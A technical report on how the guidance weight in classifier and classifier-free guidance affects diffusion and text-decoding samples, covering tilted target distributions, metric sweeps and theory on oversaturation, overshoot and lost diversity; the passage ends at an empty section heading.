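# Guidance weight and the degradation of samples in guided diffusion and decoding

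## How guidance steers a diffusion model or a language model

Guidance steers a generative model while it produces a sample, without retraining it. At each step, it pushes generation towards outputs that match a label or caption, or that a second network rates highly. The guidance weight is a number that sets the strength of this push. A moderate weight often improves samples, but a large one tends to degrade them, causing oversaturated colours, repeated textures or degenerate text.

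In this report, the *prior* is the generative model being steered, which represents what its training data look like. A *scorer* is any network that rates a sample, such as an image classifier, a model of human preferences, or CLIP, which measures how well an image fits a caption.

### Noise, the score and the denoised estimate

A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. Training takes a clean image x and mixes in Gaussian noise:

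z = x + σε

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, and σ is the *noise level*. The picture is only grainy at a small σ but completely hidden at a large one. Many papers also shrink x as the noise grows to keep the overall variance constant, which changes the constants in the formulas below but not the ideas. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes the training task as predicting the noise. Each training example combines a random image, a random noise level and random noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction.

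A network that predicts noise well also estimates the *score*, which is the gradient of log p_σ(z), where p_σ(z) is the probability density of images noised to level σ. The score points in the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the log-density fastest. It equals minus the average noise in z, divided by σ. It is a vector with as many entries as the image and is unrelated to the number that a scorer gives.

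The score leads directly to a best guess at the clean image. The formula for it carries the name of Maurice Tweedie, whom the statistician Herbert Robbins credited in 1956, according to *Tweedie Calculus* (2026):

average of x given z = z + σ² × score(z)

The left-hand side is the *denoised estimate*. *Variational Flow Models* (2024) gives a short proof. The density of noised images is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each clean image x. For a single Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density at z is (x − z)/σ². For the mixture, it is the average of these gradients, weighted by the probability of each x given z. So the score equals (average of x given z, minus z)/σ², and rearranging gives the formula.

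Because the denoised estimate is an average, it depends on the noise level σ. Suppose the data consist of two equally common values, −1 and +1, and the noisy observation is 0.5. At σ = 3, either value could easily have produced the observation, so the estimate is about 0.06, close to the midpoint. At σ = 1 it is 0.46, and at σ = 0.3 it is within a ten-thousandth of +1. With images, the same averaging makes the estimate blurry at high noise levels and sharp at low ones.

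Sampling runs the noising backwards. It starts from pure noise at the highest level. At each step the network computes the denoised estimate, which we can call x̂, and the sampler moves to a slightly lower noise level σ′ by keeping x̂ and shrinking what is left over:

z′ = x̂ + (σ′/σ)(z − x̂)

This version is deterministic, while other samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 steps to generate most of their images of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 25 in a faster variant.

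*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why diffusion models are trained at many noise levels instead of one. With little noise, the sampler gets stuck because the regions between clusters of data are nearly empty and the score there gives little direction. With a lot of noise, it moves freely but captures only coarse structure. Going from high noise to low settles the layout first and the detail later.

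The network's estimates are also more accurate in some regions than in others. A noised image is *on-distribution* if it lies where the training data, noised to the same level, have appreciable density. Training supplies many examples there and hardly any elsewhere, so the estimated score can be very inaccurate for images that are off-distribution. An unguided sampler mostly stays on-distribution, but guidance adds a force that was not part of the prior's training and can push samples into regions with few examples.

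### Classifier guidance

Suppose someone wants a picture of a corgi from a model trained on all sorts of photographs. Let c stand for the label "corgi". Bayes' rule gives

p(z | c) = p(z) p(c | z) / p(c)

Take logarithms, then gradients with respect to z. The term p(c) does not depend on z, so it drops out:

∇ log p(z | c) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(c | z)

The score for corgi pictures is therefore the ordinary score plus the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for "corgi". This holds at every noise level, provided the classifier can classify images at that level. A classifier trained only on clean photographs cannot classify noisy images, but we can give it the denoised estimate instead. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this shortcut.

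Earlier researchers had conditioned diffusion models on classifier gradients, and Dhariwal and Nichol made this method, *classifier guidance*, work at scale. They wanted to close a gap with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which then led image generation. GAN users could trade some variety for more convincing individual images. Diffusion models had no good equivalent, because simple methods such as scaling up the score or reducing the noise added during sampling produced blurry pictures. So Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on ImageNet pictures noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training data. At each sampling step, they computed the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the wanted class, multiplied it by the variance of the step and by a scale s, and added the result to the mean of the next draw.

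With s = 1, the value that follows from Bayes' rule, the classifier gave the requested classes a probability of around 50% on the finished images, but the images did not look like those classes. At s = 10, the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the images did look like the requested classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images lies from real ones, so lower is better. It was 26.2 with no guidance, worsened to 33.0 at s = 1 and improved to 12.0 at s = 10.

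Multiplying ∇ log p(c | z) by s is the same as taking the gradient of log p(c | z)^s. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 increases the ratios between them, so the sampler produces more images that the classifier labels c with high confidence and fewer that it labels c with only moderate confidence.

### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier guidance requires a second network trained on noisy images, so a ready-made classifier will not work. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) also worried that guided samples might score well on FID partly by fooling classifiers. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which tiny, meaningless changes to an image change a classifier's prediction, and FID itself relies on a classifier network.

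Their alternative, *classifier-free guidance* (CFG), needs only the diffusion model. During training, they replaced the label with a blank for a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learned both a conditional score s_c (with the label) and an unconditional score s_u (without it). Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and blanking half was consistently worse. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the results:

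s_γ = s_u + γ(s_c − s_u)

At γ = 0, the label has no effect, and at γ = 1, the result is ordinary conditional sampling. Above 1, each step extrapolates from the unconditional prediction past the conditional one.

The formula still contains an implicit classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(c | z) ∝ p(z | c)/p(z), so a generative model with the label and one without it together define a classifier. An image counts as a corgi to the extent that it is likelier among corgi pictures than among pictures in general. The gradient of that classifier's log-probability is exactly s_c − s_u, so with perfect scores, CFG is classifier guidance with this implicit classifier. With trained networks the match is only approximate. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any function, so a corresponding classifier may not exist. They take this as evidence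 that CFG does not succeed by attacking a classifier.

In practice, CFG is used more widely than classifier guidance. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls it a mainstay of the largest practical diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) attributes CFG's better images to its use of a conditional density, which has to model the whole image, while a separate classifier can get the label right and ignore most of the image. CFG takes more computation, though, because it runs the full diffusion model twice per step, and a classifier can be much smaller than the diffusion model.

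### One convention for the weight

Papers define the guidance weight differently, so the same number can mean different strengths. This report uses γ as in the formula above, where γ = 1 gives plain conditional sampling. Ho and Salimans write (1 + w)s_c − w s_u, so γ = 1 + w. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) uses the same w. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses a scale s that is identical to γ. For Dhariwal and Nichol's s, γ = s if the diffusion model has no access to the label, because the classifier does all the conditioning, and γ = 1 + s if the diffusion model already uses the label, because it contributes one unit of its own.

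| Source | Symbol | γ | Plain conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans | w | 1 + w | w = 0 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | w | 1 + w | w = 0 |
| *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* | s | s | s = 1 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, unconditional model | s | s | s = 1 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, conditional model | s | 1 + s | s = 0 |

For a pixel where s_u = 0.2 and s_c = 0.5, Ho and Salimans's formula with w = 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. The formula used here, with γ = 3, gives the same value, 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. Ho and Salimans got their best FID on 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet, 2.43, at w = 0.3 (γ = 1.3), and the strongest guidance they tried was w = 4 (γ = 5).

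Guiding an unconditional model with weight w + 1 is exactly equivalent to guiding a conditional one with weight w only if the networks are perfect. In Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments, the conditional model did better. Its FID was 9.1 at γ = 11 and 4.6 at γ = 2, while the unconditional model's was 12.0 at γ = 10.

### The distributions that guidance aims at

Changing the score suggests a change in the distribution that one samples from. For CFG the stated target is

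p_c(x)^γ p_u(x)^(1−γ)

where p_c and p_u are the conditional and unconditional densities of clean images, and the product needs rescaling so that it sums to 1. Since p_c is proportional to p_u(x) p(c | x), this is the same as p_u(x) p(c | x)^γ, the target of classifier guidance. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) states both forms and calls the first the *tilted* density. The name fits: the prior stays in place as a factor, and the label's probability tips it towards some images and away from others. As γ grows without limit, only the images with the highest p(c | x) survive.

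Suppose two images are equally common under the prior, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. At γ = 1 the tilted distribution favours the first by 60% to 40%. At γ = 5 the split is 88% to 12%. These splits describe only the target distribution, and Chidambaram and colleagues proved that guidance does not sample from it.

A label is not the only thing one can tilt towards. Given a *reward* r(x), a number that a scorer assigns to each image, the corresponding target is

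p(x) exp(λr(x))

where p is the prior and λ is the *reward scale*. Classifier guidance is the special case in which r is the log-probability of the label and λ = γ.

This distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that, among all distributions, it is the one that maximizes

expected reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the prior

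The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from the prior. It is the average, over samples from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each sample is under the new distribution than under the prior. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, large if the new distribution often produces samples that the prior almost never would, and infinite if it produces samples that the prior never would.

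To prove this, let f(x) be the ratio of the new density to the prior's at x. The objective is then 1/λ times the average, over the prior, of f × (λr − log f). Maximizing this separately at each x, under the constraint that f averages to 1 over the prior, gives log f = λr plus a constant, so f is proportional to exp(λr), which is the tilt.

In this form, 1/λ is the gain in average reward needed to justify each unit of KL divergence from the prior. If the prior would produce an image once in a million samples, a distribution that always produces that image has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8. At λ = 1, switching to that distribution is better than staying with the prior only if the image's reward exceeds the prior's average reward by more than 13.8. At λ = 10, a margin of about 1.4 is enough. The scorer's accuracy on such rare images therefore matters more as λ rises.

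Dandapanthula and Boffi also work out a case in which the tilt has an exact formula. The prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward falls with the squared distance from some point a, so the tilted distribution is also a bell curve. At λ = 1, its mean lies two thirds of the way to a and its variance is a third. At λ = 10, its mean lies 95% of the way to a and its variance is below 0.05. Even a perfect sampler would therefore lose most of its variety under a strong reward, because the tilted distribution itself has little.

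### The same idea in text

Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number called a *logit*. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities from which the next token comes. Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, so the CFG formula carries over with logits in place of scores:

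ℓ_γ = ℓ_u + γ(ℓ_c − ℓ_u)

Here ℓ_c are the logits with the prompt and ℓ_u the logits without it. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 1 with the prompt, and 1 and 1.5 without it. At γ = 1, the first token gets 73% of their combined probability. The prompt raises the first token's logit and lowers the second's. Guidance at γ = 3 amplifies both changes, so the logits become 4 and 0 and the first token's share rises to 98%.

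An outside classifier can also steer text. The procedure appends each candidate token to the text so far and uses the classifier to compute the log-probability that the extended text has the desired attribute, such as a positive tone. It then multiplies this value by γ and adds the result to the token's log-probability. With an accurate classifier, γ = 1 again matches Bayes' rule. The classifier has to judge unfinished sentences, much as an image classifier has to judge noisy images.

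A diffusion sampler adjusts the whole image at every step, so later steps can partly undo an earlier mistake, while a language model that writes token by token keeps each token it has chosen and conditions everything afterwards on it. The language model's tilt is exact for a single token, though, because the sampler can list the entire vocabulary and rescale the probabilities. But tilting every token by γ generally gives a different distribution from tilting complete texts by γ, because the rescaling factor depends on the preceding tokens.

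## What goes wrong in the samples as the weight rises

Strong guidance damages images in several ways. Some appear with CFG alone, while others appear only when an outside scorer supplies the gradient. Each common measure of image quality captures only part of the damage, so the weight that scores best depends heavily on the measure.

### The kinds of damage

As the weight rises, samples with the same caption but different starting noise lose diversity and come to resemble one another, though each image may still look good. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) found that ordinary CFG often collapsed towards a centred, homogeneous composition, while a modified form of guidance kept more variety in pose, background and colour.

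Strong guidance also exaggerates whatever distinguishes a class from the others. Ho and Salimans illustrated this by computing the tilted distribution for each of three classes of points in a plane, where each class formed a round Gaussian cloud. As the weight rose, each cloud moved away from the other two and shrank into a small region where a classifier would be most confident. Pictures of a dog breed would similarly show dogs with more distinctive markings than most real dogs of that breed.

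In an oversaturated image, colours and brightness reach extreme values, and detail disappears in the affected areas. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, removed the fine detail from both of CFG's predictions at every sampling step. The images lost some detail but were still oversaturated, so the problem lies in the broad areas of colour rather than the texture. Song and Lai suggest that small adjustments in the same direction add up over many steps until pixel values hit their limits. Their evidence for this is a few example images.

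Repeated textures are motifs or grids that recur across a picture. CFG can produce a version of this in a model that builds images from patches. *Spatial Functa* (2023) tested weights from 0 to 20 on such a model and found that large weights caused visible seams between the patches or exaggerated contrast. An outside scorer can cause repetition for a different reason. For example, if a classifier responds to fur anywhere in the image, spreading fur over the background raises its output.

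Adversarial-looking patterns raise a scorer's output without adding anything a viewer would recognise. They occur only when guidance uses a separate scorer, because they come from following the scorer's gradient towards samples that it scores too highly. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) has no separate scorer, but errors in its conditional and unconditional predictions can still grow with the weight.

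Oversaturation is weak evidence of what caused it, because steering with an external scorer can also produce it. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reward and reported colour saturation at its highest reward setting.

### What each measure registers

FID relies on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It passes real and generated images through the network, records the activations of a late layer, and compares the mean and covariance of the two sets. For a single feature, the formula is

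FID = (m_g − m_r)² + (s_g − s_r)²

where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for generated and real images.

This formula shows why FID can first fall and then rise as the weight grows. Suppose that real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some feature. Without guidance, malformed images pull the generated mean to −0.5 and widen the standard deviation to 1.1, so FID is 0.26. Moderate guidance removes most of the malformed images, which brings the mean to −0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.9, and FID drops to 0.02. Strong guidance exaggerates the feature and reduces variety, which moves the mean to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 0.4, and FID rises to 0.72. Even with the correct mean, the lost variety would give an FID of 0.36, which is higher than the FID without guidance.

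The Inception Score (IS) uses the same classifier but no real images. It is high if the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the whole set. Its maximum on ImageNet is 1,000, the number of classes. A model that produced only one flawless image per class would reach this maximum, so IS does not measure variety within a class.

Precision and recall separately measure image quality and diversity, which FID combines. Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of some real image. Recall is the share of real images whose features lie close to those of some generated image. Malformed images lower precision, and lost diversity lowers recall. Both measures depend on how one defines "close", and Song and Lai left them out of their text-to-image tests because the measures are sensitive to such settings.

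None of these measures uses the caption. The CLIP score does, but an oversaturated picture can still score well if it plainly shows what the caption describes.

Human comparisons directly test whether viewers like an image, but a rater choosing between two pictures cannot tell whether one of the models would produce almost the same picture next time. People also tend to like vivid colours, as *Guidance Matters* (2026) points out, so raters may even prefer some oversaturation.

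### The sweeps of 2021 and 2022

The first large experiments on guidance showed these measures moving in different directions. Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to guide a class-conditional model on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Ho and Salimans varied the CFG weight at 128 by 128 pixels.

| Experiment | γ | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol | 1 | 10.94 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
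| | 2 | 4.59 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| | 11 | 9.11 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Ho and Salimans | 1 | 7.27 | 82 | – | – |
| | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 | – | – |
| | 2 | 7.86 | 298 | – | – |
| | 3 | 15.93 | 377 | – | – |
| | 5 | 21.53 | 421 | – | – |

In Dhariwal and Nichol's results, precision and IS kept rising as the weight rose, while recall fell by half. They explain that FID is best at an intermediate weight because it depends on both fidelity and diversity. At γ = 11, FID was still slightly better than with no guidance, but sFID, a variant more sensitive to the spatial layout of an image, had worsened from 6.0 to 10.9.

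Ho and Salimans got their best FID at a very small weight, and by γ = 2 FID was already worse than without guidance. They describe FID as decreasing with the weight beyond the optimum, but their table shows it increasing. IS rose throughout, and they noticed saturated colours at γ = 4. They also warned that lost diversity could matter in deployed models if parts of the data are already underrepresented.

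Their results help to rule out coarse sampling steps as the cause of the damage. At γ = 5, FID was 21.55 with 128 steps and 21.45 with 1,024. If coarse sampling had been the cause, eight times as many steps should have lowered FID by more than this.

The number of steps matters when it is very small. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) found that the best of the weights it tested on ImageNet was 3 with four steps but 1.5 with eight. The best weight also varies between models, and for *Spatial Functa* it was between 4 and 5. So there is no single weight above which guidance becomes harmful.

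### The same starting noise at five weights

FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it cannot show what a larger weight does to a particular image. In *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, Luo, Yao and Li (2026) changed only the weight, keeping the starting noise and label fixed. They used publicly available models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, to generate automobiles at weights γ = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

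Moderate guidance sharpened the features of several vehicles. At γ = 10 the images were strongly saturated and had lost fine detail, and at γ = 20 patches of saturated colour hid much of the vehicle. The pattern was the same with DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler, and with Heun's method, which corrects each step by evaluating the model a second time. Both samplers used 40 steps. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with DDIM on all ten classes and again saw saturation and lost structure.

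They judged these images by eye and reported no FID for them, so the sweep shows only roughly where the damage begins. In a separate comparison with Heun's method, objects were recognisable at γ = 5 and severely distorted at γ = 7.5. Luo and colleagues attribute part of the damage to score errors that are harmless without guidance.

### Current text-to-image models

Larger models also degrade. Song and Lai generated 10,000 images with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They used 20 sampling steps and measured FID and average colour saturation.

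| Model | FID at γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 | Saturation at γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 39.9 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 91.4 | 96.4 | 112.7 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 59.3 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Saturation rose steadily in all four models, while FID changed little in three of them until γ passed 10. For comparison, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) measured a saturation of 0.33 for real MS-COCO photographs, though the two papers may not compute it identically. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had its highest CLIP score and its worst FID at γ = 15. *SAGE* (2026) tested a different text-to-image model on 10,000 prompts and found that FID worsened by 31.5 points between γ = 1 and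 γ = 10.

Song and Lai also tested SiT, a model that generates images of ImageNet classes. As γ rose from 3 to 10, its recall fell from 0.71 to 0.44 and its saturation rose from 0.36 to 0.44. Its precision still rose from 0.75 to 0.81, so this score can improve while a model's colours get worse.

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, found that the best weight γ for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was 1 for recall, 1.6 for FID, 3.5 for precision and 11.5 for the CLIP score. The model's developers recommend 4.5, which is not the best weight for any of these measures. Precision rose from 0.62 at γ = 1.6 to 0.69 at γ = 3.5, then fell to 0.61 at γ = 11.5. At high weights, therefore, the samples lose diversity and the individual images also move away from real ones.

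The weight with the best FID is probably too low for most viewers. Backour and colleagues ran an informal blind study in which 41 people cast 1,458 votes on pairs of images with the same caption and starting noise. The raters preferred γ = 4.14, which the researchers had calculated with their own rule, to the FID optimum of 1.6. The gap in ratings implies that 4.14 would win roughly 73% of direct comparisons with 1.6. It would win about 59% against γ = 2.4, but the uncertainty ranges of those two ratings overlap. The study included no constant weight above 4.14, so it does not show where viewers would begin to reject strong guidance.

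### Why a scorer cannot check its own guidance

When an external scorer guides sampling, a rising score is weak evidence that the images are improving. One can think of the score as the image's real quality plus an error. Guidance follows the gradient of this sum, so it can raise the score by improving the image or by increasing the error, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

Dhariwal and Nichol's mismatched images at s = 1 are an early example. The researchers knew the images at s = 10 were better from looking at them, because the classifier's probability could have risen whether or not the images improved.

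A scorer that plays no part in the guidance can expose reward hacking. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, for guidance and checked the results with the CLIP score. For one of the methods it compared, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 7.5 improved the ImageReward score but lowered the CLIP score.

This check works only if the second scorer does not share the first one's errors. *Guidance Matters* applied plain CFG to Stable Diffusion XL, with no scorer involved in the sampling. As the weight rose from 5.5 to 20, the images became oversaturated, yet the CLIP score went up, as did the scores from two models of human preferences, ImageReward and HPSv2. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPSv2 rose from 31.5 to 32.6. The paper attributes the higher scores to strong guidance improving the match with the prompt and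 to the preference models having learned from people who like vivid colours. A predictor of aesthetic quality that ignores the prompt did not show the same rise.

*Guidance Matters* shows how a higher effective guidance weight can be mistaken for a better method. It tests a guidance method designed to bring no real improvement, which blanks out random words in the prompt and uses the resulting prediction as an extra reference to steer away from. On 3,200 prompts, the method's images scored higher on HPSv2 than those of ordinary CFG at γ = 5.5 in 67% of cases. But its measured push along CFG's own direction was equivalent to γ = 8.3, and against ordinary CFG at that weight it won only 47% of the time.

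## Why guidance overshoots even with perfect models

Large guidance weights amplify the errors of trained networks, but they would still degrade samples somewhat if the conditional and unconditional scores were exact. The tilted distribution that guidance is meant to sample from can itself lie far from the data. Guidance also generally samples from a different distribution, which is often narrower and even further from the data.

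### A target that lies far from the data

Suppose each image is a single number. The unconditional model produces a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and the conditional model produces N(2, 1). At γ = 7.5, the logarithm of the tilted density is

−7.5(x − 2)²/2 + 6.5x²/2 = −(x − 15)²/2 + constant

So the tilted distribution is N(15, 1). Its mean is 13 standard deviations above the class mean, and its KL divergence from the class distribution is 13²/2 = 84.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm). At a typical sample from N(15, 1), the tilted density is more than 10³⁶ times the class density.

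In this example, guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly. Noise of level σ raises both variances to 1 + σ² and leaves the means unchanged, so the unconditional score is −z/(1 + σ²) and the conditional score is (2 − z)/(1 + σ²). The CFG formula combines them into (15 − z)/(1 + σ²), which is the score of N(15, 1) noised to the same level. A more accurate network or a finer sampler would not help, because the target is wrong. The ratio of the conditional density to the unconditional one is exp(2x − 2), which grows without limit, so by this measure a larger x is always a better example of the class. A reward that rises without limit can shift the target distribution in the same way.

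The example exaggerates the problem, because a population that contains many classes should be wider than any one of them. If the class means follow N(0, 1) and each class has variance 1, the whole population follows N(0, 2). For the class centred at 2, the tilted distribution then has mean 4γ/(γ + 1), which is 3.53 at γ = 7.5 and never exceeds 4. How far the target moves therefore depends heavily on how well the unconditional model covers the region around the class.

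### Noising and tilting in the wrong order

To sample from a tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the score of that distribution after noising. Guidance instead noises the conditional and unconditional distributions separately and tilts the results. If N_σ[p] stands for the distribution p noised to level σ, the two scores are

needed: ∇ log N_σ[p_c^γ p_u^(1−γ)]

used: ∇ log (N_σ[p_c]^γ N_σ[p_u]^(1−γ))

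These agree for the two bell curves of equal variance above, but in general they differ, because noising and tilting do not commute.

Chidambaram and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally common classes that never overlap. Every clean image in a class belongs to it with probability 1. Raising 1 to a power changes nothing, so the tilted distribution is the same as the class at every weight. But adding noise makes the classes overlap. For example, let one class be uniform between 1 and 3 and the other uniform between −3 and −1, with noise of level σ = 2. A noised value of 1 belongs to the right-hand class with probability 0.72, and a noised value of 3 with probability 0.94. Guidance therefore pushes samples outwards, where this probability is higher, even though it is 1 throughout the clean class. In a two-dimensional simulation with exact scores, guided samples crowded towards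 the edge of their class farthest from the other class.

Their first theorem makes this precise in one dimension. The two classes occupy the intervals [α₁, α₂] and [−α₂, −α₁], with a bound on how uneven their densities can be, and the sampler is deterministic. Let w = γ − 1. If w exceeds some constant, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(w)) the sample for the right-hand class lies in

(α₂(1 − O(1/√ln w)), α₂)

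The symbols O and Ω hide constants that do not depend on w. Nearly all samples land in a strip along the outer edge, and the strip narrows as the weight grows. It may narrow very slowly, since w must be raised to the fourth power to halve the bound on its width. The theorem therefore establishes where samples end up under extreme guidance, but it does not quantify the crowding at ordinary weights.

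The crowding occurs because the strength of guidance changes during sampling. The combined force is about 2γ − 1 times the ordinary conditional score while a noised sample looks like the wrong class, and about γ times that score when the two classes are equally likely. Once the sample clearly belongs to the right class, the conditional and unconditional scores agree and guidance has no further effect. By then, the strong early force may have carried the sample past the outer edge of the class. As the noise falls, the conditional score brings it back only as far as the edge. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found similar behaviour with a separate classifier, where larger weights bent the sampling paths further away from the classifier's decision boundary.

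Guided samples return to the requested class under quite general conditions. In *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) proved that, with exact scores, guided paths end in the region of the requested class for every γ ≥ 1, whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise. The proof assumes that the classes occupy separate, bounded, convex regions, in any number of dimensions. Each class attracts the sample towards a weighted average of its own points, and guidance adds a repulsion from the other classes. As the noise vanishes, the attraction to the requested class dominates. The result also holds for samplers with finite steps if the steps are small enough, though a larger γ may require smaller ones. Simulations with non-convex shapes gave the same outcome.

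Cao and colleagues infer that physically implausible samples come from score errors or coarse steps, not from guidance itself. This seems right for classes with sharp boundaries, where exact guidance reduces variety but each sample is still a possible member of its class. The inference does not extend to classes without boundaries. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so a guarantee that samples stay where the density is above zero does not exclude any value, including a sample at 15 from the class N(2, 1).

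### Overlapping classes

The second theorem by Chidambaram and colleagues covers such a case. Half the data follow N(1, 1) and half N(−1, 1), and guidance aims at the class centred at 1. With exact scores, a deterministic sampler and w above some constant, the final sample x satisfies

P(x ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − e^(−Ω(w²))

P(x ≥ √w) ≥ 1 − e^(−Ω(w))

A sample almost never lands on the wrong side of zero, but it almost always lands beyond √w, however large w is. The peak of the tilted density moves out much more slowly, roughly as half the logarithm of w. Most of the overshoot at large weights therefore comes from applying the tilt after noising, not from the tilted density itself.

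One can calculate the size of this effect at ordinary weights. Let u be the factor by which the clean signal has been shrunk, which rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, and let q = 1/(1 + e^(2xu)) be the probability that the noised sample belongs to the other class. The guided path then follows

dx/du = 1 + 2wq

The 1 is ordinary conditional sampling, and 2wq is the extra push from guidance, which fades once the class is clear. Solved numerically at γ = 7.5, the equation gives a median guided sample of about 3.1, while the tilted density peaks at about 1.6. At γ = 101, the median is about 10 and the peak is at about 2.5.

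*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) reports the same contrast in a two-component simulation. True tilting mainly removed samples from the region where the components overlap, so the mean moved only slightly. Strong guidance made the clouds of samples too narrow and pushed some samples into low-density regions of the original data.

With more than two classes, there may be no single direction that leads from one class away from all the others. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) studied three Gaussian classes, with one between the other two. When the weight was extremely large and the sampler took finite steps, samples of the middle class split into two clusters. The paper also proves that guidance on Gaussian mixtures raises the probability of the requested label and, with a deterministic sampler, reduces the variety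 of the samples, measured by entropy. However, a sample with a high label probability can still be atypical of its class.

### What the sampler does instead

Guidance does not sample the tilted distribution, and Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that the distribution it does sample depends on the sampler. A deterministic sampler and one that adds fresh noise produce the same distribution without guidance, but different distributions with it.

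They solved a case in which both can be worked out exactly, namely the population described earlier, with class means drawn from N(0, 1) and a variance of 1 within each class. The variances of the guided samples are

tilted distribution: 2/(γ + 1)

sampler with fresh noise: (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1)

deterministic sampler: 2^(1−γ)

All three equal 1 at γ = 1. At large weights, the variance from the deterministic sampler shrinks exponentially, while the other two shrink only in proportion to 1/γ. Bradley and Nakkiran worked with the class centred at 0, where the mean does not move. The same equations for the class centred at 2 also give the overshoot:

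| Distribution at γ = 7.5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The class itself | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| Tilted distribution | 3.53 | 0.235 |
| Guided sampler with fresh noise | 3.98 | 0.143 |
| Guided deterministic sampler | 4.80 | 0.011 |

Both samplers produce samples that are further from the class mean and less varied than those from the tilted distribution. The deterministic sampler is worse, with almost all its samples clustered nearly three standard deviations from the class mean.

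For the sampler with fresh noise, Bradley and Nakkiran also found a useful way to describe each step. The CFG formula implies that

2s_γ = s_c + s_(2γ−1)

where s_γ is the guided score at weight γ and s_c is the plain conditional score. A sampler that adds fresh noise moves twice as far along the score as a deterministic one, so one can split each of its steps into two parts. The first part, the *predictor*, is a deterministic denoising step for the plain conditional distribution. The second part, the *corrector*, is a step of Langevin dynamics, a method that moves a sample along the gradient of a log-density and adds a little noise. With enough repetitions at one noise level, Langevin dynamics would sample from that density.

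The corrector's target density has weight 2γ − 1 instead of γ, so at γ = 7.5 its weight is 14. However, the corrector takes only one small step before the noise level changes, so it doesn't converge to that target. The predictor's target is still the class distribution without guidance. The final distribution depends on the balance between the two, and nothing ensures that it matches the tilted distribution. CFG is exactly equivalent to this predictor-corrector method only in the limit of infinitely small steps, but when Bradley and Nakkiran ran the method on Stable Diffusion XL, its images looked similar to those from CFG.

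*Predictor-corrector* describes the procedure but not the distribution it produces. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* gives a general expression for that distribution as a reference distribution multiplied by an exponential correction. The correction accumulates the discrepancy between the conditional and reference scores along the whole sampling path. The expression is exact, but evaluating it requires following the path.

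### Many dimensions and many classes

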